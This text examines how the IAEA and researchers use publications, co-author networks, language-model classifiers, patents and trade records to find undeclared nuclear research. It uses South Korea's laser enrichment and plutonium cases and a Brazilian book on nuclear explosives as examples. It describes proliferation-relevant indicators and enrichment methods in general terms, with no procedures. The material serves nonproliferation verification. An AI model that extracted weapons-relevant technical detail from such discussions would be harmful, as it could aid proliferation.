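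Only the chemical enrichment experiment became known through open sources. The scientists tested whether a chemical exchange process could enrich uranium to 3% uranium-235, the level they needed for power-reactor fuel. They reached 0.72%, compared with about 0.71% in natural uranium. They gave up in 1981 and dismantled the equipment the following year. An inspector auditing the material might easily have missed the experiment. South Korea said that the oxide powder was under safeguards and that it had failed to report only the powder's use in the experiment.

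ElBaradei's report does not identify the open source, which may have been a scientific paper, an institute's annual report or a newspaper interview. South Korea supplied the information two months after admitting to the laser experiments, when agency staff had good reason to search the history of its nuclear institute. A document that had attracted no attention for two decades may have seemed more significant once the country was under investigation.

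Publications played no part in uncovering the plutonium case, as far as the report shows. In November 1997 the agency detected two particles of slightly irradiated depleted uranium with plutonium in samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul. Sampling in hot cells was still fairly new, so staff treated the result with caution. They began consultations with South Korea in December 1999, but it did not acknowledge any plutonium separation. Another set of samples confirmed the finding in October 2003. The agency asked for an explanation that December, and in March 2004 South Korea admitted that scientists had separated plutonium in the hot cells in 1982.

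South Korea estimated that the irradiated fuel had contained 0.7 grams of plutonium, less than a ten-thousandth of the 8-kilogram significant quantity, and expected that the solution from the experiment held less than 40 milligrams. But the records it had sent the agency were wrong. Its inventory for 31 May 1982 listed the fuel assembly as in the reactor core, although scientists had already dissolved it. The next year, South Korea reported the assembly as discarded and unirradiated. Officials told inspectors that no operating records or technical reports of the separation survived. A literature search would therefore probably have found nothing, although the particles were still there after 15 years.

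In the laser case, the agency knew which site it wanted to visit but could not get access. On 10 December 2002 and again on 1 April 2003, it asked to visit the laser centre of the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute (KAERI) in Daejeon. South Korea's protocol was not yet in force, so the agency could only request the visits as a voluntary "transparency measure", and the government refused both. The protocol took effect on 19 February 2004. Inspectors visited the centre in March, but the government would not let them take samples before it had submitted its first declaration. The government still insisted that its laser enrichment research involved no nuclear material.

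The declaration contradicted that. In early 2000, KAERI scientists had vaporised uranium metal and used lasers tuned to uranium-235 to separate out that isotope, a method called atomic vapour laser isotope separation. Their product averaged 10.2% uranium-235 and reached 77%. The government said that it had learned of the experiments only in June 2004 and that KAERI's president alone had authorised them. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA: Seoul's Nuclear Sins in Past*, a diplomat in Vienna doubted this because the work had involved 14 government scientists and expensive equipment, and because South Korea had tried to deceive the IAEA before.

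The protocol probably helped to produce the disclosure in two ways. Officials had to ask their institutes what research they had done, and they knew that inspectors could take samples at the laser centre after the declaration was submitted. Samples from a chamber where uranium had been vaporised could have contained traces that the government would have had to explain. If the laboratory had tested only lasers and empty chambers, it would have left no such traces, and the prospect of sampling would have put much less pressure on the government.

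The declaration was still incomplete. The laser scientists had used metal from a batch of about 154 kilograms that South Korea had made in the 1980s without reporting it, and inspectors learned of some of this work only when they traced where the metal came from. South Korea also said that some of its uranium came from a former coal mine at Goesan, but samples of that material were depleted uranium. Mined uranium has a natural isotopic composition, so part of the account was wrong. The agency was still assessing a further explanation when ElBaradei reported.

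All the failures in his findings concern nuclear material or the design of facilities where scientists used it. South Korea's comprehensive agreement required it to report both, whether or not it had a protocol. On 26 November 2004 the Board expressed "serious concern" and welcomed South Korea's cooperation, but did not refer the country to the UN Security Council. The agency had found no sign that the experiments were continuing.

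### What KAERI scientists had published about lasers

Mark Gorwitz, a researcher, had surveyed laser isotope separation in several countries in 1996. A few weeks after the disclosure of South Korea's laser programme, he updated his work on the country by searching four abstracting services and the European patent database. In *The South Korean Laser Isotope Separation Experience*, Gorwitz (2004) found that KAERI and its university partners had published in considerable detail, mostly in Korean but usually with abstracts.

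The papers covered most of the skills that the uranium experiments required. Groups at several universities had built copper vapour lasers, which can power the tunable lasers that select an isotope. KAERI scientists had developed high-temperature ovens for vaporising metals and studied how to ionise particular isotopes of gadolinium, samarium, erbium and ytterbium. In one experiment they produced 20 milligrams of ytterbium enriched to 25.8% ytterbium-168. This isotope makes up only about 0.1% of natural ytterbium, so the equipment could select a rare isotope.

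Gorwitz cites the laser expert Jeffrey Eerkens, who told the trade journal *Nucleonics Week* that a team able to enrich ytterbium could enrich a small quantity of uranium with the same equipment by changing the laser frequency. The institute's scientists also had at least three patents on laser isotope separation. One, from 2003, covered a device for separating isotopes of "lanthanum or actinium" with diode lasers. Those words in the English title may be a loose translation of lanthanides and actinides, two families of elements, the second of which includes uranium.

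KAERI scientists also published measurements in 1994 of how uranium itself, along with thorium and rubidium, absorbs laser light. A 1999 paper gave further results for uranium. Such measurements could belong to either atomic physics or enrichment research.

These two papers raise doubts about the government's assurance, repeated until August 2004, that the laser enrichment programme used no nuclear material. An analyst who compared the papers with the assurance would have had fair reason to ask about the discrepancy. The government could have answered that measuring a spectrum is not enrichment research, or that the scientists had used a commercial lamp containing a trace of uranium. KAERI did use commercial lamps for some of this work. But the question would still have been worth asking, because the agency later assessed that South Korea had carried out uranium spectroscopy between 1994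 and 1996 with depleted uranium and imported uranium metal.

Gorwitz cites no paper that reports the enrichment experiments of 2000, so a reader of the literature could have learned that South Korea was able to enrich a little uranium with lasers, but not that it had done so. Gorwitz also knew, in 2004, that the experiments had taken place. Someone reading the same abstracts in 1999 would have found a large programme with stated medical, industrial and civil nuclear aims, and nearly all of that description was true.

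Even a full research declaration might have left out much of South Korea's programme. Separating ytterbium for a medical radiation source is not specifically related to enriching nuclear material, so the country would probably not have had to declare it. Separating gadolinium is a less clear case, because engineers add gadolinium to reactor fuel to absorb neutrons, and research on better fuel may well be declarable.

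ElBaradei's report gives no reason for the agency's requests to visit in 2002 and 2003. The agency asked for exactly the right building, so papers like these may have prompted the requests, but a tip from another government would explain them equally well.

### A book on nuclear explosives in Brazil

In Brazil, a publication prompted questions but, as far as is publicly known, led to no admission of undeclared activity. Dalton Barroso, a physicist at the Army Technology Center, wrote a doctoral thesis at the Military Institute of Engineering on simulating thermonuclear detonations. MercoPress (2009) reported that the thesis interpreted models of the W-87, an American warhead. In 2009, Barroso published part of this work in a textbook, *A Física dos Explosivos Nucleares* ("The Physics of Nuclear Explosives").

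On 6 September 2009 the newspaper *Jornal do Brasil* reported that the IAEA wanted the book recalled and had demanded more information about the author's work. Secrecy News' *Brazil Book on Nuclear Weapons Draws Scrutiny* (2009) summarised the affair in English. The agency was reportedly worried that the book contained classified weapon design information and might mean that Brazil was again interested in nuclear weapons. Brazil's government refused to censor the book and rejected what it called interference by the IAEA.

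The claim that the agency wanted a recall comes from the Brazilian press, so it deserves some caution. The evidence that the agency asked questions is stronger. Mark Hibbs, a journalist who had covered nuclear affairs for decades, wrote in *Looking Back at Brazil's Boreholes* (Arms Control Wonk, 2014) that the agency wanted to know how the author was connected with the military's nuclear past, and that Brazilian officials at first disagreed about how to respond.

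The agency had some reason to ask. In the 1980s parts of Brazil's army and air force wanted to develop nuclear explosives, officially for peaceful uses such as excavation, and the air force drilled deep shafts at a base in the Amazon. President Fernando Collor closed one of them in front of photographers in 1990. Hibbs's sources told him that the shafts had been useless for a test and that the secret project never got beyond a very preliminary stage. Brazil and the agency were also at odds over inspections. Brazilian officials had limited the agency's access to enrichment facilities at Resende in 2004, as NTI noted, and Brazil was resisting an Additional Protocol, which it still had not signed when the Carnegie Endowment's *O Caleidoscópio Nuclear do Brasil* appeared.

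Barroso told Secrecy News that his research was purely academic and that the book contained no data from experiments or secret sources. Most of its physics was already public, although his numerical results for particular weapons, including the W-87, seem to have been new. He wrote in the preface that many of these results had presumably never appeared in the open literature, but that they came from well-known physical and mathematical models.

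Defence Minister Nelson Jobim went further and called the book's free circulation "eloquent proof of the non-existence of an unauthorized nuclear program". Barroso had made a similar argument, asking how he could have published the book if his interest were anything but scientific. Publication is some evidence that no secret weapons project existed, since a government running one would probably stop an army physicist from publishing bomb calculations. But it is far from proof, because officials may fail to notice a manuscript, or one part of a government may not know what another is doing. Publication did not rule out undeclared work in Egypt, where people from the country's own atomic energy authority published work that the state had not reported.

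The agency also had no research declaration to compare with the book. Even if Brazil had signed the protocol and declared every relevant project, it would have had no duty to mention Barroso's simulations, because calculating how a warhead explodes is not fuel-cycle research under Article 18. Hibbs was left wondering whether some of the book's information came from the military's earlier work. It was impossible to tell from the book, and a complete research declaration would probably not have shown it either.

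## Co-author networks and statistical methods

In the Brazilian case, the IAEA wanted to know how a physicist was connected with the military's past nuclear work. Author lists can help with such questions, because people who publish a paper together have usually worked together. Agency staff already use link analysis to find these connections. Other researchers have tried to calculate from the same records who matters most in a field, what a country is capable of, and what a scientist will work on next.

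### From author lists to a network

Software builds a co-author network by drawing each author as a point, with a line between any two who have written a paper together. In an invented example, five scientists have published three papers. Ana, Bela and Carl wrote about laser spectroscopy at a university. Carl and Dana wrote about laser optics. Dana and Emil wrote about vacuum pumps at a state enrichment institute. The network has five lines: Ana–Bela, Ana–Carl, Bela–Carl, Carl–Dana and Dana–Emil.

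Researchers use measures of centrality to express how important a person is in such a network. The simplest is the number of co-authors. Another, betweenness centrality, measures how often a person lies on the shortest chain between two others:

*B*(*v*) = (pairs of other people whose shortest chain runs through *v*) / (all pairs of other people)

If a pair has several equally short chains, each chain counts as a fraction. For each of the five scientists, the other four form six pairs. Carl is on the shortest chain for four of his pairs (Ana–Dana, Bela–Dana, Ana–Emil and Bela–Emil), and Dana is on it for three of hers (Ana–Emil, Bela–Emil and Carl–Emil).

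| Scientist | Co-authors | Pairs connected | Betweenness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Bela | 2 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Carl | 3 | 4 of 6 | 0.67 |
| Dana | 2 | 3 of 6 | 0.50 |
| Emil | 1 | 0 of 6 | 0 |

Ana and Dana have the same number of co-authors, but only Dana connects the university group with the enrichment institute, so an analyst might read her paper with Carl more closely. But the analyst can't tell from the score what she and Carl discussed. Carl may have advised on a lens and never learned what Emil does.

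Small changes in the records can greatly change the scores. If Carl and Dana had not published their paper, the network would split in two and everyone's betweenness would fall to zero. Mistaken identity can add a connection that does not exist, for example if the Dana who works with Carl and the Dana who works with Emil are two people with the same name.

Long author lists are another problem. A paper signed by 1,000 physicists at an accelerator adds 499,500 lines between co-authors to the network, many of them between people who have hardly met. Software can give less weight to lines from such papers, but somebody has to choose the weights.

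### What physics papers indicate about a country

Kas, Khadka and colleagues (2012) used network analysis to describe the capabilities, relative positions and connections of countries that produce knowledge relevant to nuclear weapons. They studied 21,080 nuclear physics papers posted on the preprint site arXiv between 1992 and 2010. They combined the network with text mining, in which software looks for characteristic words, to link papers with four classes of capability.

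Most nuclear physics papers on arXiv would be of little use to an analyst checking a research declaration. They mainly report theory and basic experiments, such as calculations of nuclear structure or measurements of nuclear collisions. Article 18 exempts such work, so a country could publish thousands of these papers without having to declare any of the research.

The papers may still give some indication of a country's potential. A state with many experimental nuclear physicists has people who can handle radiation detectors, run reactor calculations and train others. But enrichment and reprocessing also depend heavily on mechanical and chemical engineers, who post on arXiv much less often. Posting habits also changed over those 18 years and differed between countries, so some of any apparent growth in capability may reflect more scientists using the site.

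*Dynamic Network Analysis of Nuclear Science Literature for Research Influence Assessment* (Chatterjee, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) studied 33,517 nuclear research papers from 2000 to 2019 in Scopus, a broad commercial index of scientific literature. The researchers, from the US Department of Energy's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), argued that centrality describes only the shape of a network, and that analysts should also consider how information spreads through it over time.

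The program by Chatterjee and colleagues looks for influential authors by simulation. In the usual form of this problem, called influence maximisation, a few authors start with an idea and pass it to each of their collaborators with some probability. The software repeats the simulation many times and searches for the starting group whose idea reaches the most people. Chatterjee and colleagues made the search depend on topic, since an author who is influential in reactor physics may be unknown in waste chemistry.

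In its summary, PNNL calls the case study a proof of concept. Influence is a questionable guide to undeclared research because the most influential authors publish a lot and have many collaborators, whereas an engineer on a secret project may publish very little. The method seems better suited to finding a country's leading experts in a subject. An analyst could then check whether their institutes appear in the declaration.

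### North Korea's foreign co-authors

Papers with foreign co-authors can reveal research in a state that publishes little about itself. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009, so the agency has no current research declaration to check. But a North Korean scientist who works with a colleague abroad may publish in a foreign journal, and the paper may show the scientist's institute and research subject.

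Joshua Pollack and Scott LaFoy surveyed these joint papers in *North Korea's International Scientific Collaborations* (2018), published by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies in California. They identified at least 100 with recognisable significance for dual-use technology, weapons of mass destruction or other military purposes. This is not a count of weapons projects, because dual-use technology also has civilian applications, and it covers much more than the nuclear fuel cycle. Most of the foreign partners were from Chinese institutions.

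Such papers can also help governments check compliance with sanctions. In 2016 the UN Security Council told states to suspend most scientific and technical cooperation with people sponsored by or representing North Korea. A joint paper gives the foreign institution's government a specific collaboration to ask about, though the work may predate the restriction. Author addresses can also show which North Korean institutes have access to foreign expertise. Research done without foreign partners would leave no such record, and North Korea has good reason to do its most sensitive work that way.

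### Classifying abstracts with a language model

Before analysts can map a field, they need to decide which papers belong to it. The IAEA has published no error rate for its tools for predicting relevance, but a US team has published figures for a language model called NukeLM. In *NUKELM*, Burke, Pazdernik and colleagues (2021) continued training RoBERTa, a general-purpose language model, on Department of Energy abstracts. They then trained it to classify abstracts by whether they concerned the nuclear fuel cycle.

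The team used 198,564 labelled abstracts for this second stage, including 23,268 related to the fuel cycle, and held back a tenth for evaluation. Of the abstracts NukeLM flagged, 83% were relevant (its precision), and it found 80% of all the relevant ones (its recall). In 10,000 abstracts with the same share of relevant ones, about 1,170 would be relevant. The model would find about 940 of them, miss about 230 and wrongly flag about 200 others.

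Its overall accuracy of 95.7% is less informative, since a program that labelled every abstract irrelevant would score about 88%. The extra training on nuclear texts helped only modestly, since the original RoBERTa model reached a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.77 on the same task. In a collection where relevant papers are rarer, a larger share of the flagged abstracts would be irrelevant.

If a project produces several papers, the software may need to catch only one. With 80% recall, it would miss three out of three papers less than 1% of the time if its errors were independent. Its errors are probably correlated, because a group that uses unusual language in one abstract is likely to do so in the next.

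The labels are a bigger problem for checking declarations. Burke and colleagues took them from the subject categories in the Department of Energy's database and chose nine that matched the top level of the IAEA's Physical Model. One of the nine is nuclear physics and radiation physics, much of which is basic science that no state has to declare. Atomic and molecular physics counts as irrelevant. KAERI's measurements of how uranium absorbs laser light would probably fall into that category, even though they were among the more useful clues in the South Korean literature. If an abstract had several categories, the team used only the first.

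NukeLM could therefore apply its labels perfectly and still discard the papers an analyst most wanted to see. To fix this, safeguards specialists would need to label abstracts according to the two research duties. They might not need to label an enormous number, because Burke and colleagues found that NukeLM needed fewer labelled examples than ordinary RoBERTa to perform equally well. But both models performed poorly with only 754 examples.

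NukeLM is small by current standards, and newer general models might well classify abstracts more accurately. Almeldein, Alnaggar and colleagues (2025) describe Oak Ridge National Laboratory's later examination of such models for scientific work in *Exploring the Capabilities of the Frontier Large Language Models for Nuclear Energy*. But helping scientists with nuclear energy research is a different task from picking out undeclared work, and success at it would not provide the missing error rates.

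### Forecasting who will work with whom

Another PNNL team tried to forecast changes in a research community. In *Anticipating Technical Expertise and Capability Evolution in Research Communities*, Horawalavithana, Ayton and colleagues (2023) built networks of scientists, institutions and research subjects from Scopus and Web of Science. For nuclear science, they trained their model on papers from 2015 to 2018, adjusted it with papers from 2019, and used it to forecast the connections in papers from 2020 and 2021. They also tested the method on AI research.

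For each new connection, the model had to rank the correct answer among 200 randomly chosen alternatives. The team scored it by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's position. A correct answer scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth. Random guessing would average about 0.03.

In nuclear science, the model scored 0.93 for the institution a scientist would work with, 0.48 for the next co-author and 0.22 for the next research subject. Institutions are easy to forecast because most scientists have the same employer from one paper to the next. Research subjects, which had the lowest score, matter most to an analyst comparing papers with a declaration.

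Most nuclear collaborations in the data were also repeats. In the Web of Science data, only 7% of the test connections involved a scientist, institution or subject that the model had not seen in training. All the models the team tried were worse at forecasting new partnerships between scientists and institutions than repeated ones. This is a serious limitation because undeclared work would more likely show up as an unexpected change, such as a metallurgist starting to publish with an enrichment institute. Collaborations from China were the hardest to forecast.

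The test was also easier than an analyst's real task, because it ranked the right co-author against only 200 alternatives. If nine of them rank ahead of the right co-author, and the 200 are typical, then about 300 of the 6,700 authors in the Web of Science data would rank ahead too, which is too many to investigate.

The sample also limits what the results mean for safeguards. To reduce gaps in the network, Horawalavithana and colleagues kept only authors with at least 20 Web of Science papers from 2015 to 2021. This cut the collection from 531,000 papers to 48,000 and probably removed most people who publish less often because their work is secret or industrial. The team selected papers using 51 keywords, which included "centrifuge" and "spent fuel" but also "civil engineer" and "international community", so some of the remaining papers may have had little to do with nuclear technology.

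### Inferring where a scientist's research is heading

A third PNNL study, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning based Bayesian Goal Inference Method* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2023), came closest to examining whether publications can give advance warning of a nuclear project. The team adapted an idea from research on drivers, in which software with data on many past journeys can estimate a driver's destination from the first few turns. They treated a scientist's successive papers as the turns and a later research subject as the destination.

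Their test case was the Open Pool Australian Lightwater reactor (OPAL), a 20-megawatt research reactor that Australia built openly to produce medical isotopes and neutron beams. They chose one paper about it, a 2008 conference paper on cryogenic engineering. Five of its nine authors had earlier publications in Scopus. They tested whether the method could predict from those publications that the five would publish on this subject.

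The team collected 29,196 Scopus records, 278 of them papers by the five authors and the rest by their co-authors. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to find groups of words that tend to occur together in 270 of the five authors' papers, and settled on ten such groups, or topics. They then gave every paper in the collection a weight for each topic. Dividing each weight into five ranges gives almost ten million possible combinations, but the papers occupied only 603, which the team called states.

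The team represented each author's career as a path from state to state and recorded the number of years between papers at each move. They ignored consecutive papers in the same state and obtained 403 author trajectories. The OPAL paper was in state 35, so the team treated that state as the correct destination and picked three states with different main topics as alternatives. Other authors' trajectories also ended in state 35, so reaching it meant publishing on a similar mix of topics, not necessarily on OPAL.

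The team then used inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer specifies rewards and software learns which behaviour earns them. The inverse method starts with observed behaviour and estimates the rewards that would make it likely. For each of the four destinations, the team took between 14 and 18 trajectories that ended there and adjusted the rewards until the simulated authors visited each state about as often as the real ones. They left the five test authors out of this training.

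The final stage used Bayes' theorem, which updates a probability when new evidence arrives. Suppose an author moves from state *s* to state *s′*, and *G* is a possible destination. Let *Z*(*s* → *G*) be the total probability of all paths from *s* to *G* of up to 14 steps, under the behaviour learned for that destination. The evidence from the move is the ratio

*R* = *Z*(*s′* → *G*) / *Z*(*s* → *G*).

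The ratio is above 1 if the move made the destination easier to reach and below 1 if it made it harder. The software multiplies this ratio by a prior probability, which reflects how often authors in the training set went from *s* to *G*. It then divides the result by the sum of these products over all 603 states. This gives *q*, the probability of that destination given one move.

For the whole path so far, the software adds up the values of *q* for each destination. If *Q*₁ to *Q*₄ are the four totals, the probability of destination *i* is

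*P*ᵢ = *Q*ᵢ / (*Q*₁ + *Q*₂ + *Q*₃ + *Q*₄).

In an invented example with two moves, the OPAL state has values of 0.03 and 0.04, which total 0.07. The other three destinations have totals of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. The final formula then gives OPAL a probability of 70%, though neither move on its own gave it more than 4%. This happens because the formula covers only those four destinations, and most scientists in a real search would be heading somewhere else.

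### What three out of five can show

Thomas and colleagues report that they could infer the correct destination early 60% of the time, or for three of the five authors. For those three, the correct destination, state 35, had the highest probability after one or two observed steps, at least 11 steps before they reached it. For the fourth author, a wrong destination was the most probable for the first eight steps, and the correct one became the most probable only after ten. For the fifth, a wrong destination remained more probable until the 13th step, when the two were almost equal.

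Five cases are too few to estimate a success rate. Even if the cases were independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for three successes in five would run from about 15% to 95%. Someone choosing at random among the four destinations would get at least three of the five right about 10% of the time. The five scientists were co-authors of the same paper and may well have written others together, so they provide less evidence than five unrelated scientists would.

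The test gave the method information that an analyst would not have. The team knew when each author reached state 35 and started each path 14 steps before that point, but an analyst following a living scientist would not know where to start. The topics also came largely from the five test authors' own papers, although the team left out eight papers from 2008 to reduce the overlap with the target. Eleven steps may not be much warning either, since an author who made eight moves a year would take them in less than a year and a half.

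In this case the warning also came too late to reveal the reactor. The method had to predict a 2008 paper about OPAL, which was already public knowledge and had first sustained a chain reaction in August 2006.

The study provides no false-alarm rate, because all five test authors reached the OPAL state. To measure false alarms, the team would have had to run the method on authors who never reached it and count how often it predicted they would. The dataset would have allowed at least a rough test, because training used at most 63 of the 403 trajectories and the main test used five.

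The method would also be harder to apply to secret programmes. It is trained on scientists whose papers show them moving into a new field, but a centrifuge engineer in a secret plant may never publish on centrifuges. If that engineer stops publishing, analysts have no later moves to observe. They would also need enough past examples of scientists who moved into secret enrichment work, and these are scarce. Training on open enrichment research would be easier, but people in secret projects may behave differently.

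The journal version, *Early Inference of Nuclear Technology-Directed Research Activities of Authors from Scientific Publications* (Thomas, Weems and colleagues, 2024), describes a method that could apply to organisations and countries as well as individuals. It presents the OPAL case as a proof of concept and suggests that the method could help choose which activities to investigate further. That is a reasonable aim, but inferring a country's intentions takes more than predicting the topic of a scientist's next paper.

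### Testing the methods on known cases

None of the three PNNL tests that reported scores measured how well software finds undeclared research. Burke and colleagues scored NukeLM against subject labels, Horawalavithana and colleagues scored forecasts of published connections, and Thomas and colleagues used a public reactor project. Deliberate concealment may make performance considerably worse. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) says that autonomous detection in the related field of thermal imaging remains difficult because states deliberately obscure the signs of nuclear activity.

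South Korea would make a useful test case. Researchers could give the software only the papers available at the end of 1999, just before the laser enrichment experiments, and have it rank the world's laser groups for an analyst's attention. They would have to choose the settings without using anything the IAEA learned in 2004. A high rank for KAERI would mean little by itself, because the institute had one of the larger laser programmes and published a lot about it. They would also need to count how many similar groups, in countries with no known undeclared experiments, ranked above it.

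Egypt could provide a second test, though its irradiation experiments and pilot plant would require different search terms. The comparison groups would be a problem in both cases, because a country with no known undeclared experiments may have some that nobody has found.

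## Patents and trade records

Engineers in industry publish fewer papers than academics, but their employers often apply for patents, and to do so they have to explain how the invention works. Analysts can therefore use patents to find research that never reaches a journal. Equipment purchases can point to research that nobody has described in public.

### What a patent record contains

A patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention for a limited time, usually 20 years from filing. The published record names the inventors and the applicant, normally the employer that will own the patent. It also gives the filing date, a technical description and a list of claims, which are numbered sentences defining what the applicant wants to protect. Lawyers tend to write claims broadly, so an analyst is more likely to find useful details, such as a rotor's material or operating pressure,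 in the description.

The share of research that appears in patents varies a lot between technologies. For *Supporting the Additional Protocol declarations on nuclear research and technology* (2021), Sevini, Caponetti and colleagues searched a European Commission platform for documents from 1996 to 2020 on some of the manufacturing activities listed in Annex I of the Additional Protocol. The platform combines scientific abstracts, EU-funded projects and more than 22 million patents.

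| Subject | Documents found | Share that were patents |
|---|---|---|
| Gas centrifuges | 485 | 34% |
| Laser-based isotope separation | 68 | A minority |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | 273 | About 20% |
| Reactor control rods | 1,980 | More than half |

Toshiba and Hitachi were the two most active organisations in control rods. Nearly all their documents were patents, and neither had foreign partners, so a search of journals or a co-author network would have largely missed them. Control rod research that such a firm funds itself usually falls outside both duties to declare research. But under Article 2.a.(iv) the state must describe the scale of control rod manufacture at each location, so a group of patents could still give an analyst reason to check whether the state has declared a factory.

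The laser search shows how much a patent search depends on its wording. It found patents only from Japan and the United States, although Gorwitz had found a KAERI patent from the same period. The search terms may have been too narrow, or the platform may have lacked an English version of the text.

### Why an early filing can appear late

El Gebaly and colleagues called patents an early indicator because scientists and companies often file before they publish elsewhere. In most countries an invention must be new on the day of filing, so inventors who publish first can lose the right to a patent. The United States gives inventors a year after publishing to file.

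Patent offices normally keep applications confidential for 18 months from the earliest filing date, so an analyst cannot read an application as soon as it is filed. In a hypothetical example, a state institute develops a component for laser enrichment without using uranium.

| Date | Event | What becomes available to the IAEA |
|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | The institute tests the component | Nothing |
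| June 2024 | It files a patent application | Nothing |
| July 2024 | It submits a paper to a journal | Nothing |
| March 2025 | The journal publishes the paper | The paper |
| May 2025 | The state declares its research for 2024 | The declaration |
| December 2025 | The patent office publishes the application | The application |

The institute filed its patent application before it submitted the paper, but analysts could read the paper nine months before they could read the application. The application would have been the earlier source if the institute had held the paper back until 2026 or never written it.

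A late patent can still help to date the work. Its filing date shows that the inventors had worked out the idea by June 2024, whereas a journal paper may not give the dates of the experiments. If the state left the project out of its 2024 declaration, it will find it harder to argue that the work began too late to include.

Some patent applications never become public. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US government can order inventors to keep an application secret and can withhold the patent while the order lasts. US law also bars patents on inventions that are useful only in atomic weapons. Other governments have similar powers, and a state with a secret enrichment project could use them or tell its engineers not to file.

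A patent can also describe work that nobody has done. US rules allow "prophetic" examples, in which the applicant describes an experiment and predicts its result. Applicants are supposed to avoid the past tense in these examples, so "we heat the sample" may describe a plan rather than a completed experiment. The difference in tense is easily lost in translation. A patent is therefore good evidence that somebody had an idea, but weaker evidence that a laboratory carried out research the state had to declare.

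### What purchases can reveal

A team testing centrifuge rotors needs equipment even if it publishes and patents nothing. Suppose an institute that publishes only on farm machinery buys vacuum pumps, carbon fibre, a balancing machine and sensitive pressure gauges. Each purchase has ordinary explanations, but together they might suggest rotor tests. Engineers must buy equipment before they use it, so these signs may appear before any paper.

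The IAEA set up a nuclear trade analysis unit in November 2004, after Libya's secret weapons programme exposed an international procurement network. Tarvainen, the unit's head, explained in *Unfair Trade* (2009) that its work rests on the premise that a state developing an undeclared programme has to buy sensitive items on the open market and leaves traces when it does. Baute and Ardhammar (2018) wrote in *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* that the agency's trade analysts supplied about 90 reports in 2017 to the groups that evaluate states.

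The analysts' most direct source is the export reports that states file under Article 2.a.(ix) of the Additional Protocol. A state must report each export of the equipment and non-nuclear material listed in Annex II, including the item, the quantity, the date and the place where the buyer intends to use it. The agency can ask the importing state to confirm this information. States file the reports every quarter, so analysts receive them much sooner than the yearly research update.

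Annex II is out of date, though. Sevini and colleagues point out that it reproduces a 1995 list from the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. By 2019 the group had revised its list a dozen times, but nobody had updated Annex II. The annex also leaves out most dual-use equipment. A research laboratory can do a lot with such equipment alone, including nearly everything in the farm-machinery institute example.

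In 2006 the agency therefore began inviting governments to share additional information, voluntarily and in confidence, about exports they had refused to license and suspicious enquiries their companies had received. By the end of 2007 it had contacted about 20 states. An enquiry can be useful even if it doesn't lead to a sale. If a trading firm asks for a price on 500 tubes of a special steel and the manufacturer declines, customs will have no shipment to record, but the agency may still learn what the buyer wanted.

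Tarvainen reports that several states were already providing this information, but the agency could not require it. Its secretariat had proposed that the Board ask every member state for such data, but the committee considering the proposal could not agree on a recommendation. The agency also did not regularly receive the notices of refused exports that members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group send one another. A state can decline to take part if it wants to protect its exporters or has itself been helping the buyer.

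### Customs codes and control lists

Trade statistics cover many more countries than the voluntary reports. In *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, Mead describes how analysts compare states' declarations with public records such as the United Nations Comtrade database. They monitor uranium and reactor parts regularly, and other items, including lasers, mass spectrometers and carbon fibre, case by case.

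The main difficulty is that customs and export-control officials classify goods for different purposes. Customs services use the Harmonized System, which sorts all traded goods into about 5,000 groups with six-digit codes. Export controls depend on technical specifications that these codes do not record. *Understanding nuclear trade* (Versino, Cojazzi and Contini) illustrates this with pressure transducers, some of which can measure uranium hexafluoride gas in a centrifuge plant. Exporters will most likely declare the controlled models under code 9026.20, which covers every instrument for measuring the pressure of a liquid or gas.

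Price can narrow the search. Controlled transducers cost around $1,000 each, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated instruments. Versino and colleagues calculated the average price per item in each monthly trade record and kept the records between $800 and $1,200. Because this is only an average, a record of 50 instruments worth $50,000 could be 50 controlled transducers, or 40 cheap gauges at $100 and ten specialised instruments at $4,600. The method would also miss ten controlled transducers recorded in the same month as a thousand cheap gauges, because the average price would be well below $800.

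To find the codes worth watching, Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, estimated how likely trade under each code is to be nuclear:

*P*(nuclear | code) = *P*(nuclear | listed) × *P*(listed | code)

The last term is the share of trade under the code that meets a Nuclear Suppliers Group specification. The term before it is the share of those goods that buyers use for nuclear purposes. Experts estimated the order of magnitude of each. If 1% of the trade under a code met the specification and a tenth of that was for nuclear use, one part in a thousand of the trade would be for nuclear use. The formula leaves out goods just below the specification, which a careful buyer might deliberately choose.

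Only 17 commodities ranked high enough to include. Natural uranium, enriched uranium, reactors and fresh fuel elements received the highest rating. Machinery for separating isotopes was rated only medium, though it would seem to be a strong sign of enrichment research. Pressure transducers did not make the list. So customs codes work best for uranium and finished nuclear equipment, which states mostly have to report anyway, and are much less useful for research laboratory equipment.

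### Suspicious buyers in shipment records

Individual shipment records are more informative than national totals because they may name the buyer and seller. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year pilot project by NTI and C4ADS, a non-profit organisation that investigates illicit networks. In the pilot, screening by product code did little to identify new suspects, so the team looked instead at who traded with whom.

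For Pakistan, C4ADS started with 55 organisations that the US or Japanese government had linked to the country's nuclear procurement. It identified their foreign suppliers, then searched for those suppliers' other customers in Pakistan. This turned up 3,080 new names from about 36,000 shipments. C4ADS judged some companies particularly risky, and the US Commerce Department later added at least six of them to its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Most of the 3,080 may well be ordinary customers, since a supplier of industrial valves sells to many kinds of business.

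The team also trained an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress records and reconstruct them, on the shipments of companies with no reported connection to a weapons programme. They then ran all the shipments through it. Records that it reconstructed badly were unusual and might deserve attention. This produced 50 leads for analysts from 4.3 million rows, and the Commerce Department later listed four of the companies. Arterburn and colleagues give no false-alarm rate for the other 46, some of which may be guilty but uncaught. It is also unclear whether the department had its own evidence or relied partly on the same records.

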